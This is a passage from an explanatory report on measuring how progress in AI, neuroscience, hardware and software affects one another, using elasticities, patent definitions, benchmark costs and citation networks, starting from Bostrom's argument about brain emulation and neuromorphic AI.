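# Measuring how progress in AI, neuroscience, hardware and other fields affects one another

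## What it means for progress in one technology to speed another

Progress in one technology often depends on progress in others. Better lenses gave biologists the microscope, and cheaper computers let weather forecasters run larger models. Two technologies are coupled when faster progress in one changes the pace or timing of progress in the other. The strength of this coupling matters to anyone who funds or restricts research, because a decision about one field may unintentionally speed or slow a neighbouring one.

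The best-known case in writing about AI concerns the brain. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared several routes to machines with human-level intelligence, two of which start from neuroscience. One of these, whole brain emulation, means running a scanned brain's detailed structure as a computer program. Bostrom outlined the procedure in a September 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections to produce a map called a connectome. Researchers would then add models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very large computer. This requires difficult engineering but no deep new theory of how thought works.

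Designers of neuromorphic AI copy principles from the brain, such as its layered handling of perception, but leave out the biological detail. They do not reproduce any particular person's brain.

Bostrom argued that people worried about AI could increase the danger by speeding up brain emulation research, even if an emulated human would be easier to control than an AI built from scratch. The research might never get as far as an emulation. Along the way, neuroscientists would collect a great deal of anatomical data and build much better models of the cortex, and AI developers could use both to build neuromorphic AI first. He thought this would probably be worse than AI designed from first principles, because engineers can copy pieces of a brain without understanding them, and the resulting AI would not have human motives by default.

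Bostrom called this kind of link a "technology coupling" and credited the term to the researcher Carl Shulman. He defined it as a predictable timing relationship between two technologies, in which work on one has "a robust tendency to lead to the development of the other". This can happen because the first is a necessary precursor to the second, or because the second is an obvious and tempting next step. He gave the brain case as a hypothetical example and said it was debatable how strong the coupling was.

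The debate depends on how useful unfinished emulation research would be to AI developers. An emulation project needs accurate models of small parts of the brain, and it could in principle assemble them without learning how cognition works. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) similarly distinguished neuromorphic AI, which needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, from emulation, which needs more knowledge of its details. If the two routes rely on different neuroscience, progress toward one speeds the other less than it seems to.

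A more recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues for a strong coupling, because brain science yields noisy, partial results long before complete ones, and AI developers can use whatever works. The coupling would be weak if a project gathered all its brain data in the last 5% of its course, which the essay calls possible but very unlikely. It allows for an exception in connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, because a wiring map need not reveal how the brain learns. The coupling with AI may therefore be strong for one branch of neuroscience and almost absent for another. Neither side has quantified the coupling, and AI has meanwhile advanced much further than emulation.

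In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, turned Bostrom's example into a general research question. In *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, it asked whether there are other pairs of seemingly separate fields "with success on one implying great progress on the other". The institute suggested one candidate, a proposed physical principle called causal entropy that might serve both AI and nanotechnology. It also asked whether anyone could achieve whole brain emulation without producing neuromorphic AI slightly earlier or shortly afterwards. Answering either question with evidence requires knowing what sort of link to look for and how to express its size.

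### How one field can affect another

Some technologies are necessary precursors of others. Brain emulation, for example, needs both a scan of a particular brain and rules for how neurons respond and change over time. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, each is useless without the other. But faster progress in scanning brings emulation closer only while scanning is the bottleneck. If good scanners already exist and the rules for neurons do not, a better scanner will not make emulation arrive sooner.

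One field can also speed another by providing a tool that the second field could usually manage without, but only more slowly. For example, AI provides connectomics with software that traces neurons through stacks of microscope images. The software makes mistakes, and in one dataset covering a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting them. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole human brain would take roughly 300 billion hours, according to the 2026 memo. Every improvement in the software reduces that total.

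Fields can share ideas without sharing equipment. The McCulloch–Pitts neuron, a simple mathematical model of a nerve cell, gave AI its first artificial neurons. Bostrom lists it among many ideas that AI borrowed from other fields, along with reinforcement learning, inspired by behaviourist psychology, and genetic algorithms, inspired by the theory of evolution. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge produced in one field raises output in another.

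A field can also speed up its suppliers by buying from them. For example, video game developers taught chip designers little about making chips, but players wanted realistic pictures, and the money they spent on graphics processors paid for faster ones.

Fields also compete for money and trained people, so an advance in one can slow a neighbouring field. A government that starts a large emulation programme, for example, might take the money from ordinary neuroscience. Bostrom points out that neuroscience as a whole might then gain nothing, unless emulation happened to advance it more effectively than the work it displaced.

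Finally, two fields may advance together because their progress has a common cause. Eth traced the inputs to neuromorphic AI, whole brain emulation and AI built from the ground up, and found that all three rely on computing hardware. Cheaper chips would therefore speed up both neuroscience and AI, even if neither field influenced the other.

Two fields are coupled when a change in the pace of one alters the pace or timing of the other, whether through precursors, tools, ideas, demand or competition. A common cause does not count as a coupling between the two fields it affects. For example, if AI and neuroscience were linked only by their use of the same hardware, and a donor doubled the number of AI researchers while chip prices stayed the same, this would not affect neuroscience. Hardware is coupled to each field separately. This definition is broader than Bostrom's, which covers only links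 strong enough to make one development lead predictably to another and excludes cases where one field slows another.

Most pairs of fields have several of these links at once. AI researchers have taken ideas from neuroscience, neuroscientists use AI tools, the two fields may compete for the same mathematically trained graduates, and both use the same computers. We can therefore infer little about how the fields affect each other just from seeing that both have grown quickly.

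### Coupling as an elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Applied to two technologies, A and B, it is:

elasticity of B with respect to A = percentage change in B's pace ÷ percentage change in A's pace

If 10% faster progress in A makes B advance 3% faster, the elasticity is 0.3. If B does not respond to A, the elasticity is zero. The elasticity includes only the change in B that A causes. If a common cause sped up A by 10% and B by 3% in the same year, the ratio would also be 0.3, but the elasticity might be zero.

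Elasticities are directional, so the effect of AI on chips has a different elasticity from the effect of chips on AI, and both may be positive. Eth describes a loop in which faster hardware lets researchers test algorithms more quickly and use methods that need heavy computation, and better algorithms can find better chip designs. Such a loop amplifies the original push. If the elasticity is 0.3 from A to B and, purely for illustration, 0.5 from B to A, an outside push that speeds A by 10% speeds B by 3%, which speeds A by a further 1.5%, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. In the end, A runs about 11.8% faster and B about 3.5% faster.

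Progress in one field can also take decades to affect another. McCulloch and Pitts published their model neuron in 1943, and artificial neural networks came to dominate AI only in the 2010s. A study of effects within the first five years would have found almost none. Researchers should therefore report an elasticity with the time span it covers, because a low figure over a short span may mean only that the effect has not yet appeared.

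The elasticity can be negative. If two fields compete for money, 10% faster progress in A might slow B by 1%, an elasticity of −0.1. When several links operate together, a researcher observes roughly their sum. For example, a gain of 0.3 through shared ideas and a loss of 0.1 through competition give a net elasticity of 0.2. A net elasticity near zero can therefore result from two strong effects that cancel out, and it would rise if the competition for money ended.

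The elasticity describes pace, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns dates and, above all, which technology comes first. To get from one to the other, one also needs to know how far away each technology is. Imagine that at present rates emulation would arrive in 21 years and neuromorphic AI in 20. A funder now makes emulation research permanently 10% faster, which brings its arrival forward to about 19.1 years. What happens to the order depends on the elasticity of neuromorphic AI with respect to emulation research. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

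| Elasticity | Emulation arrives | Neuromorphic AI arrives | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 years | 20.0 years | Emulation |
| 0.3 | 19.1 years | 19.4 years | Emulation |
| 0.6 | 19.1 years | 18.9 years | Neuromorphic AI |
| 1 | 19.1 years | 18.2 years | Neuromorphic AI |

The funder's plan works only if the elasticity is below a threshold of just under 0.5. Above that, it merely brings neuromorphic AI sooner. The starting gap matters just as much. If emulation had been 25 years away, the same push would have brought it to 22.7 years, too late to come first at any elasticity of zero or more. Bostrom likewise argued, without numbers, that speeding up emulation changes the order only if the two dates start close together and AI is slightly ahead.

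As an extreme case, he imagined a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would change no outcome, because it would be equivalent to measuring time in different units. The order in which technologies arrive can change if some respond more strongly than others.

### Patents, citations and other basic terms

Saying that a field advanced 10% faster requires something to count, and patents are a common choice. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor publishes how it works. Patent offices date each patent and sort it by technology, so their files are a long record of who invented what, and when. The record is incomplete because companies keep many inventions secret and some kinds of advances are hard to patent.

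Patents and scientific papers cite earlier work, and researchers can count these citations across millions of documents. If patents on chip design begin to cite papers on machine learning, knowledge has probably passed from one field to the other. But authors sometimes cite work that did not influence them, and patent examiners add references that the inventor may never have seen. Tools and demand can also speed up a field without producing any citations.

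Some technologies are coupled with many fields at once. Economists call a technology a general-purpose technology if it is widely used, keeps improving and prompts inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Electric motors replaced steam engines, and they also led manufacturers to redesign their factories and invent machines that would have made no sense before. A product can be in every home and still not be a general-purpose technology if it prompts little invention elsewhere.

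Differential technological development is the policy of speeding protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones to improve the order in which they arrive. Bostrom discussed coupling because it limits this policy. Speeding up a good technology is of little use if the only way to reach it is to develop a very harmful one first. The working paper *Differential technology development* considers more beneficial links. Some technologies reduce the risks of others or can replace them, as low-emission energy can replace fossil fuels, and governments might deliberately speed up their development.

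### The order of work

To measure the coupling between two fields, such as AI and neuroscience, a researcher first has to decide what counts as each field and what counts as progress in it. The elasticity will depend on those choices. The researcher then traces citations, shared tools and the movement of people to see whether there is a route by which one field could affect the other. If there is a plausible route, the researcher can test whether past growth in one field helps to forecast later growth in the other, beyond what can be forecast from the second field's own history.

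Even when progress in one field predicts progress in another, a third factor may be driving both, so the next step is to test whether one causes the other. The best tests use events that suddenly change one field but not a similar one, such as an unexpected funding cut or an export ban. Once there is good reason to think the effect is real, researchers can estimate its size, its delay and the conditions under which it holds. Only then can forecasters use the estimate to predict the order in which technologies will arrive, and funders use it to choose which ones to speed up.

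## Choosing where each field begins and how to measure its progress

To measure whether AI speeds up another field, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which inventions count as AI. Several reasonable rules exist, and they pick out very different inventions. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applies four of them to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

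### Four definitions of an AI patent

The simplest rule is a keyword search. Hötte and colleagues searched the full text of each patent for a list of about 40 terms from earlier economic research, including "machine learning", "neural network" and "robot". Other researchers can easily repeat the search, but it misses any branch of AI whose vocabulary is not on the list.

Another rule counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one paper in the artificial intelligence category of Web of Science, an index of research papers. This finds inventions that draw on academic research, but only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any science, and the rule misses any AI patents among the rest.

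The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, identifies AI patents by combining keywords with the codes that patent offices use to sort inventions. Its method covers AI techniques, functions such as vision and language, and uses in fields such as health. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has the broadest definition. It trained a machine-learning model on examples from eight branches of AI, which then classified millions of other patents by their text and citations. Many of the patents it labels as AI are for products that merely use AI.

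| Definition | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Average yearly growth, 2000–2009 | Average yearly growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 5% | 21% |
| Citations to science | 178,004 | 10% | 11% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 9% | 18% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 9% | 12% |

Depending on the definition, AI made up anywhere from 3% to 17% of the US patents granted in 2019. The four definitions together label about 732,000 patents as AI, but they agree on only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. Fewer than one in five patents that met the keyword definition also met the other three. Even if all of them had, the overlap would have been only about 7%, so part of the disagreement comes from the definitions labeling different numbers of patents.

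Small differences within one approach also affect how many patents a search finds. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) also followed WIPO's advice to combine keywords with classification codes, but searched for the keywords only in patent titles. It found 132,000 AI patents from 1976 to 2019. Hötte and colleagues, using the WIPO method, found more in a period 14 years shorter.

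The choice of definition can decide how strong a coupling appears to be. Suppose a neighbouring field's growth rate was 10% higher in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and AI caused the whole increase. Under the keyword definition, AI's own growth rate rose from 5% to 21%, an increase of 320%, so the elasticity would be about 0.03, which indicates almost no coupling. Under the science definition, AI's growth rate rose by only about 10%, so the elasticity would be about 1, which indicates a very strong coupling. AI patenting also varies so much from year to year that Hötte and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the four growth rates. An elasticity based on any one of them would be very uncertain.

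Under all four definitions, AI patenting grew over the period as a whole, and so did the number of patents outside AI that cite AI patents. The citations come from a wide range of technologies. The four samples score between 0.73 and 0.81 on the generality index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly citations are spread over fields. The keyword sample scores highest and the much larger USPTO sample lowest.

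The results on concentration are also fairly consistent. The top four companies hold 12% to 18% of the AI patents owned by businesses, and IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five under every definition. None of the samples shows a steady rise in concentration over the three decades. These results cover only patented inventions, so a few companies could still control most of the data or computing power.

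Other conclusions depend on the definition. The keyword and WIPO samples show AI patenting accelerating sharply in the 2010s, while the other two show much steadier growth. From 2010 to 2017, 52% of AI patents relied on public research funding under the science definition, but only 22% did under the USPTO's. The gap is partly due to the science definition selecting patents that cite academic papers, which are more likely to come from publicly funded research. The data for all these results end in 2019, before large language models became widespread.

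### Counts, performance and cost

Researchers also have to choose a unit of progress. Some studies count outputs, such as papers or patents. Others measure performance, such as accuracy or speed, or track the cost of a fixed amount of performance. Some researchers use patent citations to estimate how fast a technology is improving, which helps when nobody has recorded its performance.

For AI, the usual performance measure is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Scores can rise because the technology is better or because developers spend more on each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by tracking the cost of reaching a given score, and finds that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. This cost is a better guide to what other fields can afford to use than the benchmark score itself, which shows what the best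 models can do at any price.

For chips, a common measure is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. Its growth rate depends on which chips a researcher includes. In an earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the figure doubled every 2.07 years (about 40% growth a year) for the graphics processors typically used in machine-learning research, but every 2.95 years (about 26% a year) for the top processors of their time. A newer analysis, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, uses sales and price data for 24 AI chips, including models from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, but does not include later price cuts for some of them.

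The figures also depend on how performance and cost are defined. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses each chip's theoretical top speed at 32-bit precision. AI developers usually train models with less precise, faster calculations, so they may get more performance per dollar than the chart suggests. Cost is the inflation-adjusted purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling. Halving a chip's power use would therefore not improve its score, even if it made AI research much cheaper.

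The best-known measure of progress in neuroscience is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years over five decades, or grown roughly 10% a year. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) concluded that the trend had continued, and showed even faster growth for calcium imaging, which uses fluorescent markers to film the activity of many cells.

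More recent estimates of the doubling time for electrodes are somewhat shorter. The neuroscience blog post *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) gave corrected doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimated 5.2 years for electrodes, using recordings made after 1990, and 1.6 years for imaging. At those rates, the number of neurons recorded grew by about 14% a year with electrodes and 54% a year with imaging. A researcher studying the link between AI and neuroscience could use either rate.

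The faster figure probably overstates progress. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that recording from a given number of neurons has come to mean different things as methods have diversified. Electrodes can time individual signals to within a millisecond, whereas calcium imaging often samples each neuron only 1 to 30 times a second and can miss individual signals. Signal quality also varies much more in imaging.

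Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a fairer unit: the number of neurons multiplied by the number of useful samples per second, which is capped at 200. For example, imaging a million neurons five times a second yields five million measurements a second, while recording 5,000 neurons with electrodes at the full 200 samples per second yields one million. The imaging experiment covers 200 times as many neurons but collects only five times as much data. On this measure, recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

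Progress in neuroscience can also be measured by cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. They attribute the fall partly to AI tracing software. Counting only the number of neurons recorded would miss this effect of AI, because recording and mapping are separate tasks. The cost figures are not perfectly comparable over time, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of worms and fish.

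### Measuring a benefit in the receiving field's own unit

The clearest evidence that AI helps another field is progress toward a goal that field already has. Hurricane forecasters, for example, want to predict a storm's path and strength as far ahead as possible. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in Nature that their AI model gave forecasters about an extra day. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

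This tells us much more about AI's effect on forecasting than the number of papers about AI and weather would. Forecasters can check every prediction against what the storm did, and publishing more papers does not improve the score. The average also matters more than any single success, which could be luck. For example, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle.

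The extra day is an improvement over earlier models, but official forecasts may not have improved by the same amount. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center blend several models and also use live data from aircraft and satellites. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next. He also said physics-based models provided the baseline for training the AI models. The extra day is therefore partly a result of decades of earlier weather research.

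To turn the extra day into an elasticity, a researcher would also need to know how fast forecasts were improving before AI and how much AI had advanced. Still, the unit is sound, so better data on timing would be enough to calculate the elasticity.

### Why counts are becoming less reliable

Counting papers was a better way to measure progress when every paper took a lot of human effort. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes the recent rise partly to AI tools that make parts of research faster and easier.

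Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, but this doesn't mean that AI research now advances six times as fast. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that arXiv was receiving more thin papers of narrow scope and more "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several submissions.

But some of the growth may reflect more research. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that people working with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. We cannot tell from the number of submissions how much of the increase comes from faster research and how much from faster writing.

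Measuring progress by counting papers could lead researchers to see false couplings between AI and almost every other field. If neuroscientists used AI to write twice as many papers about the same discoveries, a study based on paper counts would find that AI had doubled the pace of neuroscience, even though it had changed only how neuroscientists publish.

In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi complains that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The limit also makes arXiv counts from before and after October 2026 hard to compare as measures of progress.

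Citations have also become less reliable. A study by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 made-up references in preprints posted in 2025, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. Anyone using citations to trace how ideas move between fields now has to remove the false ones first.

Software is the clearest example of how much the choice of unit matters. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, and measured the tools' effect at six stages of production.

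| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people have become the bottleneck because they still have to review the code and prepare it for release. Part of the gap may also exist because the most autonomous AI agents cannot publish software themselves. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that this is why the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases.

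Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit to users. New apps increased in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Users may need more time to find good new apps, and the data do not cover software that companies build for themselves. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore use the same study to report that AI multiplied software output by 17, raised it by 30% or had no visible effect on use.

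### A checklist for comparing two fields

Before estimating how strongly two fields are coupled, a researcher should settle five points.

1. Define the boundary of each field and check whether the two overlap. The USPTO's definition of AI includes AI hardware, and the keyword list includes "neuromorphic computing". In a study of AI and chips, or of AI and neuroscience, some patents could therefore count as progress in both fields. The fields would then seem to move together because of double counting.

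2. Choose a unit that people in the receiving field would accept as progress. It should be hard to raise just by producing more text or code. If counts are the only data available, it is safest to use them for the years before AI writing tools became common.

3. Allow enough time for the effect to appear. Hötte and colleagues found that patents citing AI patents from the 1990s came 13 to 14 years later on average. For AI patents from the 2010s, the average was only about four years, but mainly because the data stopped in 2019. Comparing the two decades fairly would require giving each patent the same number of years to collect citations.

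4. Decide whether to use a plain or a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal percentage changes, which suits elasticities and quantities that keep doubling. It works less well for scores with a maximum. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, its score is only about 6% higher, but it makes half as many mistakes. The two fields may also need different scales. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, each doubling of the neurons recorded is likely to add a similar number of points to the accuracy with which models predict brain activity. Recording would then grow exponentially while prediction improved in a straight line, even though the two were closely linked.

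5. Repeat the calculation with a second definition of each field and report both results. If the elasticity is 0.3 under one definition and 0.4 under another, the exact boundary matters little. If it is 0.03 under one and 1 under another, as in the patent example, the researcher has learned more about the definitions than about the coupling.

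## Tracing influence between neuroscience and AI through citations

Researchers can classify papers as AI or neuroscience and count how often each field cites the other. These counts suggest which field has drawn on the other. Studies find that AI has reached every part of neuroscience, though AI papers circulate mostly within a few subfields. AI researchers now rely less on sciences of the mind than they once did. Researchers disagree about how much this shows about neuroscience's influence on AI, because an important idea can be cited rarely.

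### From a list of citations to a table of fields

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, explain how to turn patent citations into a table of fields. The same method works for papers, and it starts from two tables. Table H records who cites whom: the entry in row p and column q is 1 if paper p cites paper q, and 0 if it does not. Table B assigns papers to fields: the entry in row p and column i is 1 if paper p belongs to field i. Multiplying these tables gives three different measures of how fields are linked. (B′ means B with its rows and columns swapped.)

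| Calculation | What the entry for fields i and j counts |
|---|---|
| B′HB | Citations from papers in field i to papers in field j |
| (HB)′(HB) | Co-citations: how often the same paper cites both fields |
| B′B | Shared classification: papers that belong to both fields |

The preprint's co-citation formula has BH where it should have HB. BH is generally undefined, because B has one column per field while H has one row per paper. One sentence in the main text also gives the direction of the citation table backwards. The rows of B′HB are the citing fields.

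A toy case with four papers and two fields shows how the calculation works.

| Paper | Field | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscience | Nothing |
| 2 | AI | Paper 1 |
| 3 | AI | Papers 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Both | Paper 2 |

The product HB counts each paper's references to each field. Paper 2 cites neuroscience once, Paper 3 cites each field once, and Paper 4 cites AI once. Multiplying by B′ then adds up these references by the field of the citing paper, which gives two citations from AI to neuroscience, two from AI to AI, and one from neuroscience to AI. The total is five, even though the papers contain only four citations, because Paper 4 belongs to both fields and its one reference is counted twice.

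Pichler and colleagues avoid this by splitting each patent's membership among its fields. If Paper 4 counts as half neuroscience and half AI, the total is four again:

| Citing field | Citations to neuroscience | Citations to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 0 | 0.5 |
| AI | 2 | 1.5 |

AI cites neuroscience four times as often as neuroscience cites AI, so in this tiny example knowledge flowed mainly from neuroscience to AI. Researchers often divide each row by its total to get shares. Here, 57% of AI's citations go to neuroscience, and 100% of neuroscience's citations go to AI. The 100% is based on only half a citation, so reporting the counts beside the shares helps keep readers from mistaking it for total dependence.

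Co-citation is less informative because it doesn't show the direction of influence. Only Paper 3 cites both fields, so the co-citation count is 1 for neuroscience with AI and 1 for AI with neuroscience. These two counts are always equal, because a paper that cites both fields adds equally to each. If Paper 1 were the AI paper and Papers 2 and 3 were the neuroscience papers, the direction of influence would reverse, but the co-citation count would still be 1.

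Two fields can have a high co-citation count without ever citing each other, for example if medical researchers often cite both. Co-citation can identify fields that later authors consider related, but it cannot show which one influenced the other. Shared classification has the same limitation. In the toy case, it counts one paper, Paper 4, but does not show what each field contributed to it.

### Correcting for the size and age of fields

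A field that publishes a lot will receive many citations even if authors choose their references at random. Older works have also had more time to collect citations. Pichler and colleagues describe a correction, taken from earlier work on patent networks, that compares the actual number of citations with the number expected by chance.

The procedure takes all the citations made in one year to works from a given year, such as citations made in 2000 to patents from 1997, and randomly reassigns the cited works. The shuffled citations span the same number of years as the real ones, and large fields still receive more of them, so neither age nor field size can explain a difference between the two. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the expected number of citations for each pair of fields and a standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance.

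Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such group contains 1,000 citations between different fields. AI works made 200 of them, and neuroscience works received 100. By chance, neuroscience would get a tenth of AI's citations, or 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. If AI cited neuroscience 35 times, the count would be about four standard deviations above the expected number. If it did so 25 times, the count would be only 1.3 above, and Pichler and colleagues would drop the link, since they keep only links at least 2 standard deviations above. In their study, which used links among 9.83 million US patents to forecast patenting, the correction made little difference to the results.

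The score measures how surprising a link is, so it rises with the size of the dataset even when the link is no stronger. A count 10% above the expected number would score about 0.5 in this example, but 5.3 in a dataset a hundred times larger. Dividing the actual count by the expected one is a better way to compare the strength of links across datasets.

### Where AI has spread within neuroscience

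*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025), the most detailed study of AI's spread through neuroscience, combines citations with a map of papers' topics. It covers 855,691 papers from 421 neuroscience journals, published from 1970 to 2020, each with at least ten references and ten citations. Of these, 26,374, or about 3%, had an AI keyword in the title or abstract. The sample leaves out conference papers and preprints, where much AI research appears.

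To draw the map, Fontaine used a language model called SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers with similar vocabulary get similar lists. A second program reduced each list to two coordinates, which gave each paper a point on the map, and a third grouped the points into nine regions.

AI papers appear in every region, but very unevenly. About 36% are in a region covering brain networks and neurological disorders such as epilepsy and schizophrenia. Another 24% are in a large region on the biology of the central nervous system, and 22.5% are in a small, isolated region on the mathematics of neural networks. The region for Parkinson's disease has 0.02%.

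Fontaine also asked whether AI concepts had become central to each region. The study's database labels every paper with topics, and Fontaine linked topics that appeared on the same paper. Each topic in the resulting networks has a score from 0, at the thinly connected edge, to 1, at the densely connected core. AI topics moved towards the edge in almost every region. Their average score fell from 0.57 in 1970 to 0.20 in 2020 in the region on brain networks and disorders, and from 1 in 1983 to 0.34 in the region on the mathematics of neural networks. It rose only in the region on Parkinson's disease, which had just four AI topics.

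Fontaine interprets this as a sign that neuroscientists use AI as a general method without taking new concepts from it. But the networks keep every topic that has appeared since 1970, and a new specialist topic usually starts with few links. AI produced hundreds of such topics, which would have lowered AI's average score even if its older topics stayed central. Topics unrelated to AI may have become less central too. The decline is therefore weak evidence that AI became less important to neuroscientists' thinking.

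The citation results are more informative. Fontaine measured how widely the papers citing a given paper are scattered across the map:

spread = √(average squared distance to the citing papers) ÷ distance to the farthest paper on the map

For example, if three papers cite a study from distances of 1, 2 and 2, the average squared distance is 3 and its square root is about 1.7. If the farthest paper on the map is 10 away from the study, the spread is 1.7 / 10, or about 0.17. A spread of 1 would mean every citation came from as far away as possible. Dividing by the farthest distance makes the comparison fairer to papers in the middle of the map, which have no very distant neighbours.

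AI papers spread more widely than other neuroscience papers in 1976, at the height of interest in expert systems, and in 1989, at the height of interest in neural networks. Since the 1990s they have mostly spread less widely. Their average spread fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, just as deep learning was becoming popular across science. In the larger regions, the papers that cite AI work come mainly from the region that produced it. AI papers spread more widely than others in only two regions, the one for Parkinson's disease and the one for brain tumours and muscle wasting.

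These distances are rough because flattening 768 numbers into two loses a lot of information. On average, only 10.8% of a paper's 100 nearest neighbours remained among its nearest 100 on the flat map. When Fontaine guessed each paper's subfield from its neighbours, accuracy fell from about 70% before flattening to about 51% afterwards. The table of citations between regions depends less on exact distances, and it also shows that AI papers mostly cite work close to their own, which makes the result more credible.

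Fontaine concludes that AI benefits only the subfields of neuroscience that produce it. The data don't support so broad a conclusion, because the study follows AI papers published in neuroscience journals. If epilepsy researchers and vision researchers both take the same neural network from a computer science conference, both benefit from AI without citing each other. The study shows that neuroscientists seldom pass AI work from one subfield to another, but it does not establish how much each subfield gets directly from AI researchers.

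*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), a broader study of 67.9 million papers in six fields, suggests that neuroscience is not unusual. Scientists who adopted AI received 3.16 times as many citations as those who did not, but research using AI covered a narrower range of topics and was followed by less engagement among scientists. AI seemed to speed up work in established areas with plenty of data. But these are correlations, and scientists in such areas may just have been more likely to adopt AI.

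### Who does the AI work in neuroscience

Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, looked at the researchers who wrote nearly the same set of papers. Of 886,074 authors, 188,325 (21%, although the study prints 16%) had published at least one AI-related paper. Only 5,400 of them had AI keywords in at least half of their papers.

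The occasional users had mostly trained in biomedical fields, much like neuroscientists who never published on AI. The 5,400 specialists came mainly from computer science and engineering, and fewer than half of them had published in journals classed as neuroscience, neurology or neuroimaging. About a third of the AI work appeared in 23 of the 421 journals.

Fontaine and colleagues counted the papers that authors with AI publications had written with authors who had none, then compared this count with those from 100 networks in which they had shuffled the partnerships at random. Throughout the period, the two groups collaborated less often than expected by chance. The gap widened until about 2015 and then began to narrow.

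The evidence from references is more mixed. The disciplines that AI papers cite became more similar to those that other neuroscience papers cite, which suggests that AI was becoming part of the field. But AI papers also drew increasingly on computer science, and physiology, one of the foundations of neuroscience, influenced them less after 2000. If new AI methods reach neuroscience mainly through a few thousand specialists, a shortage of them could limit how much the field gains from faster progress in AI.

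By 2019, about 10% of new papers in the sample involved AI. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025), a conference poster, used the language model GPT-4o to sort about 50,000 papers and found continued growth, again concentrated in some subfields. From 2015 to 2022, AI-related work grew by 18% a year in neuroinformatics, 12% in computational neuroscience and 10% in neuroimaging. In cognitive and behavioural neuroscience, AI-related work levelled off from 2013.

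The Emerging Technology Observatory counts English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience. Between 2019 and 2024, India produced 3,993, the United States 2,868 and China 2,839. Annual output grew by 254% in India, 144% in China and 57% in the United States, although American articles received nearly twice as many citations each as Indian ones. Like shared classification in the toy case, these counts show that the fields increasingly overlap, but not which one is influencing the other.

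### What AI cites

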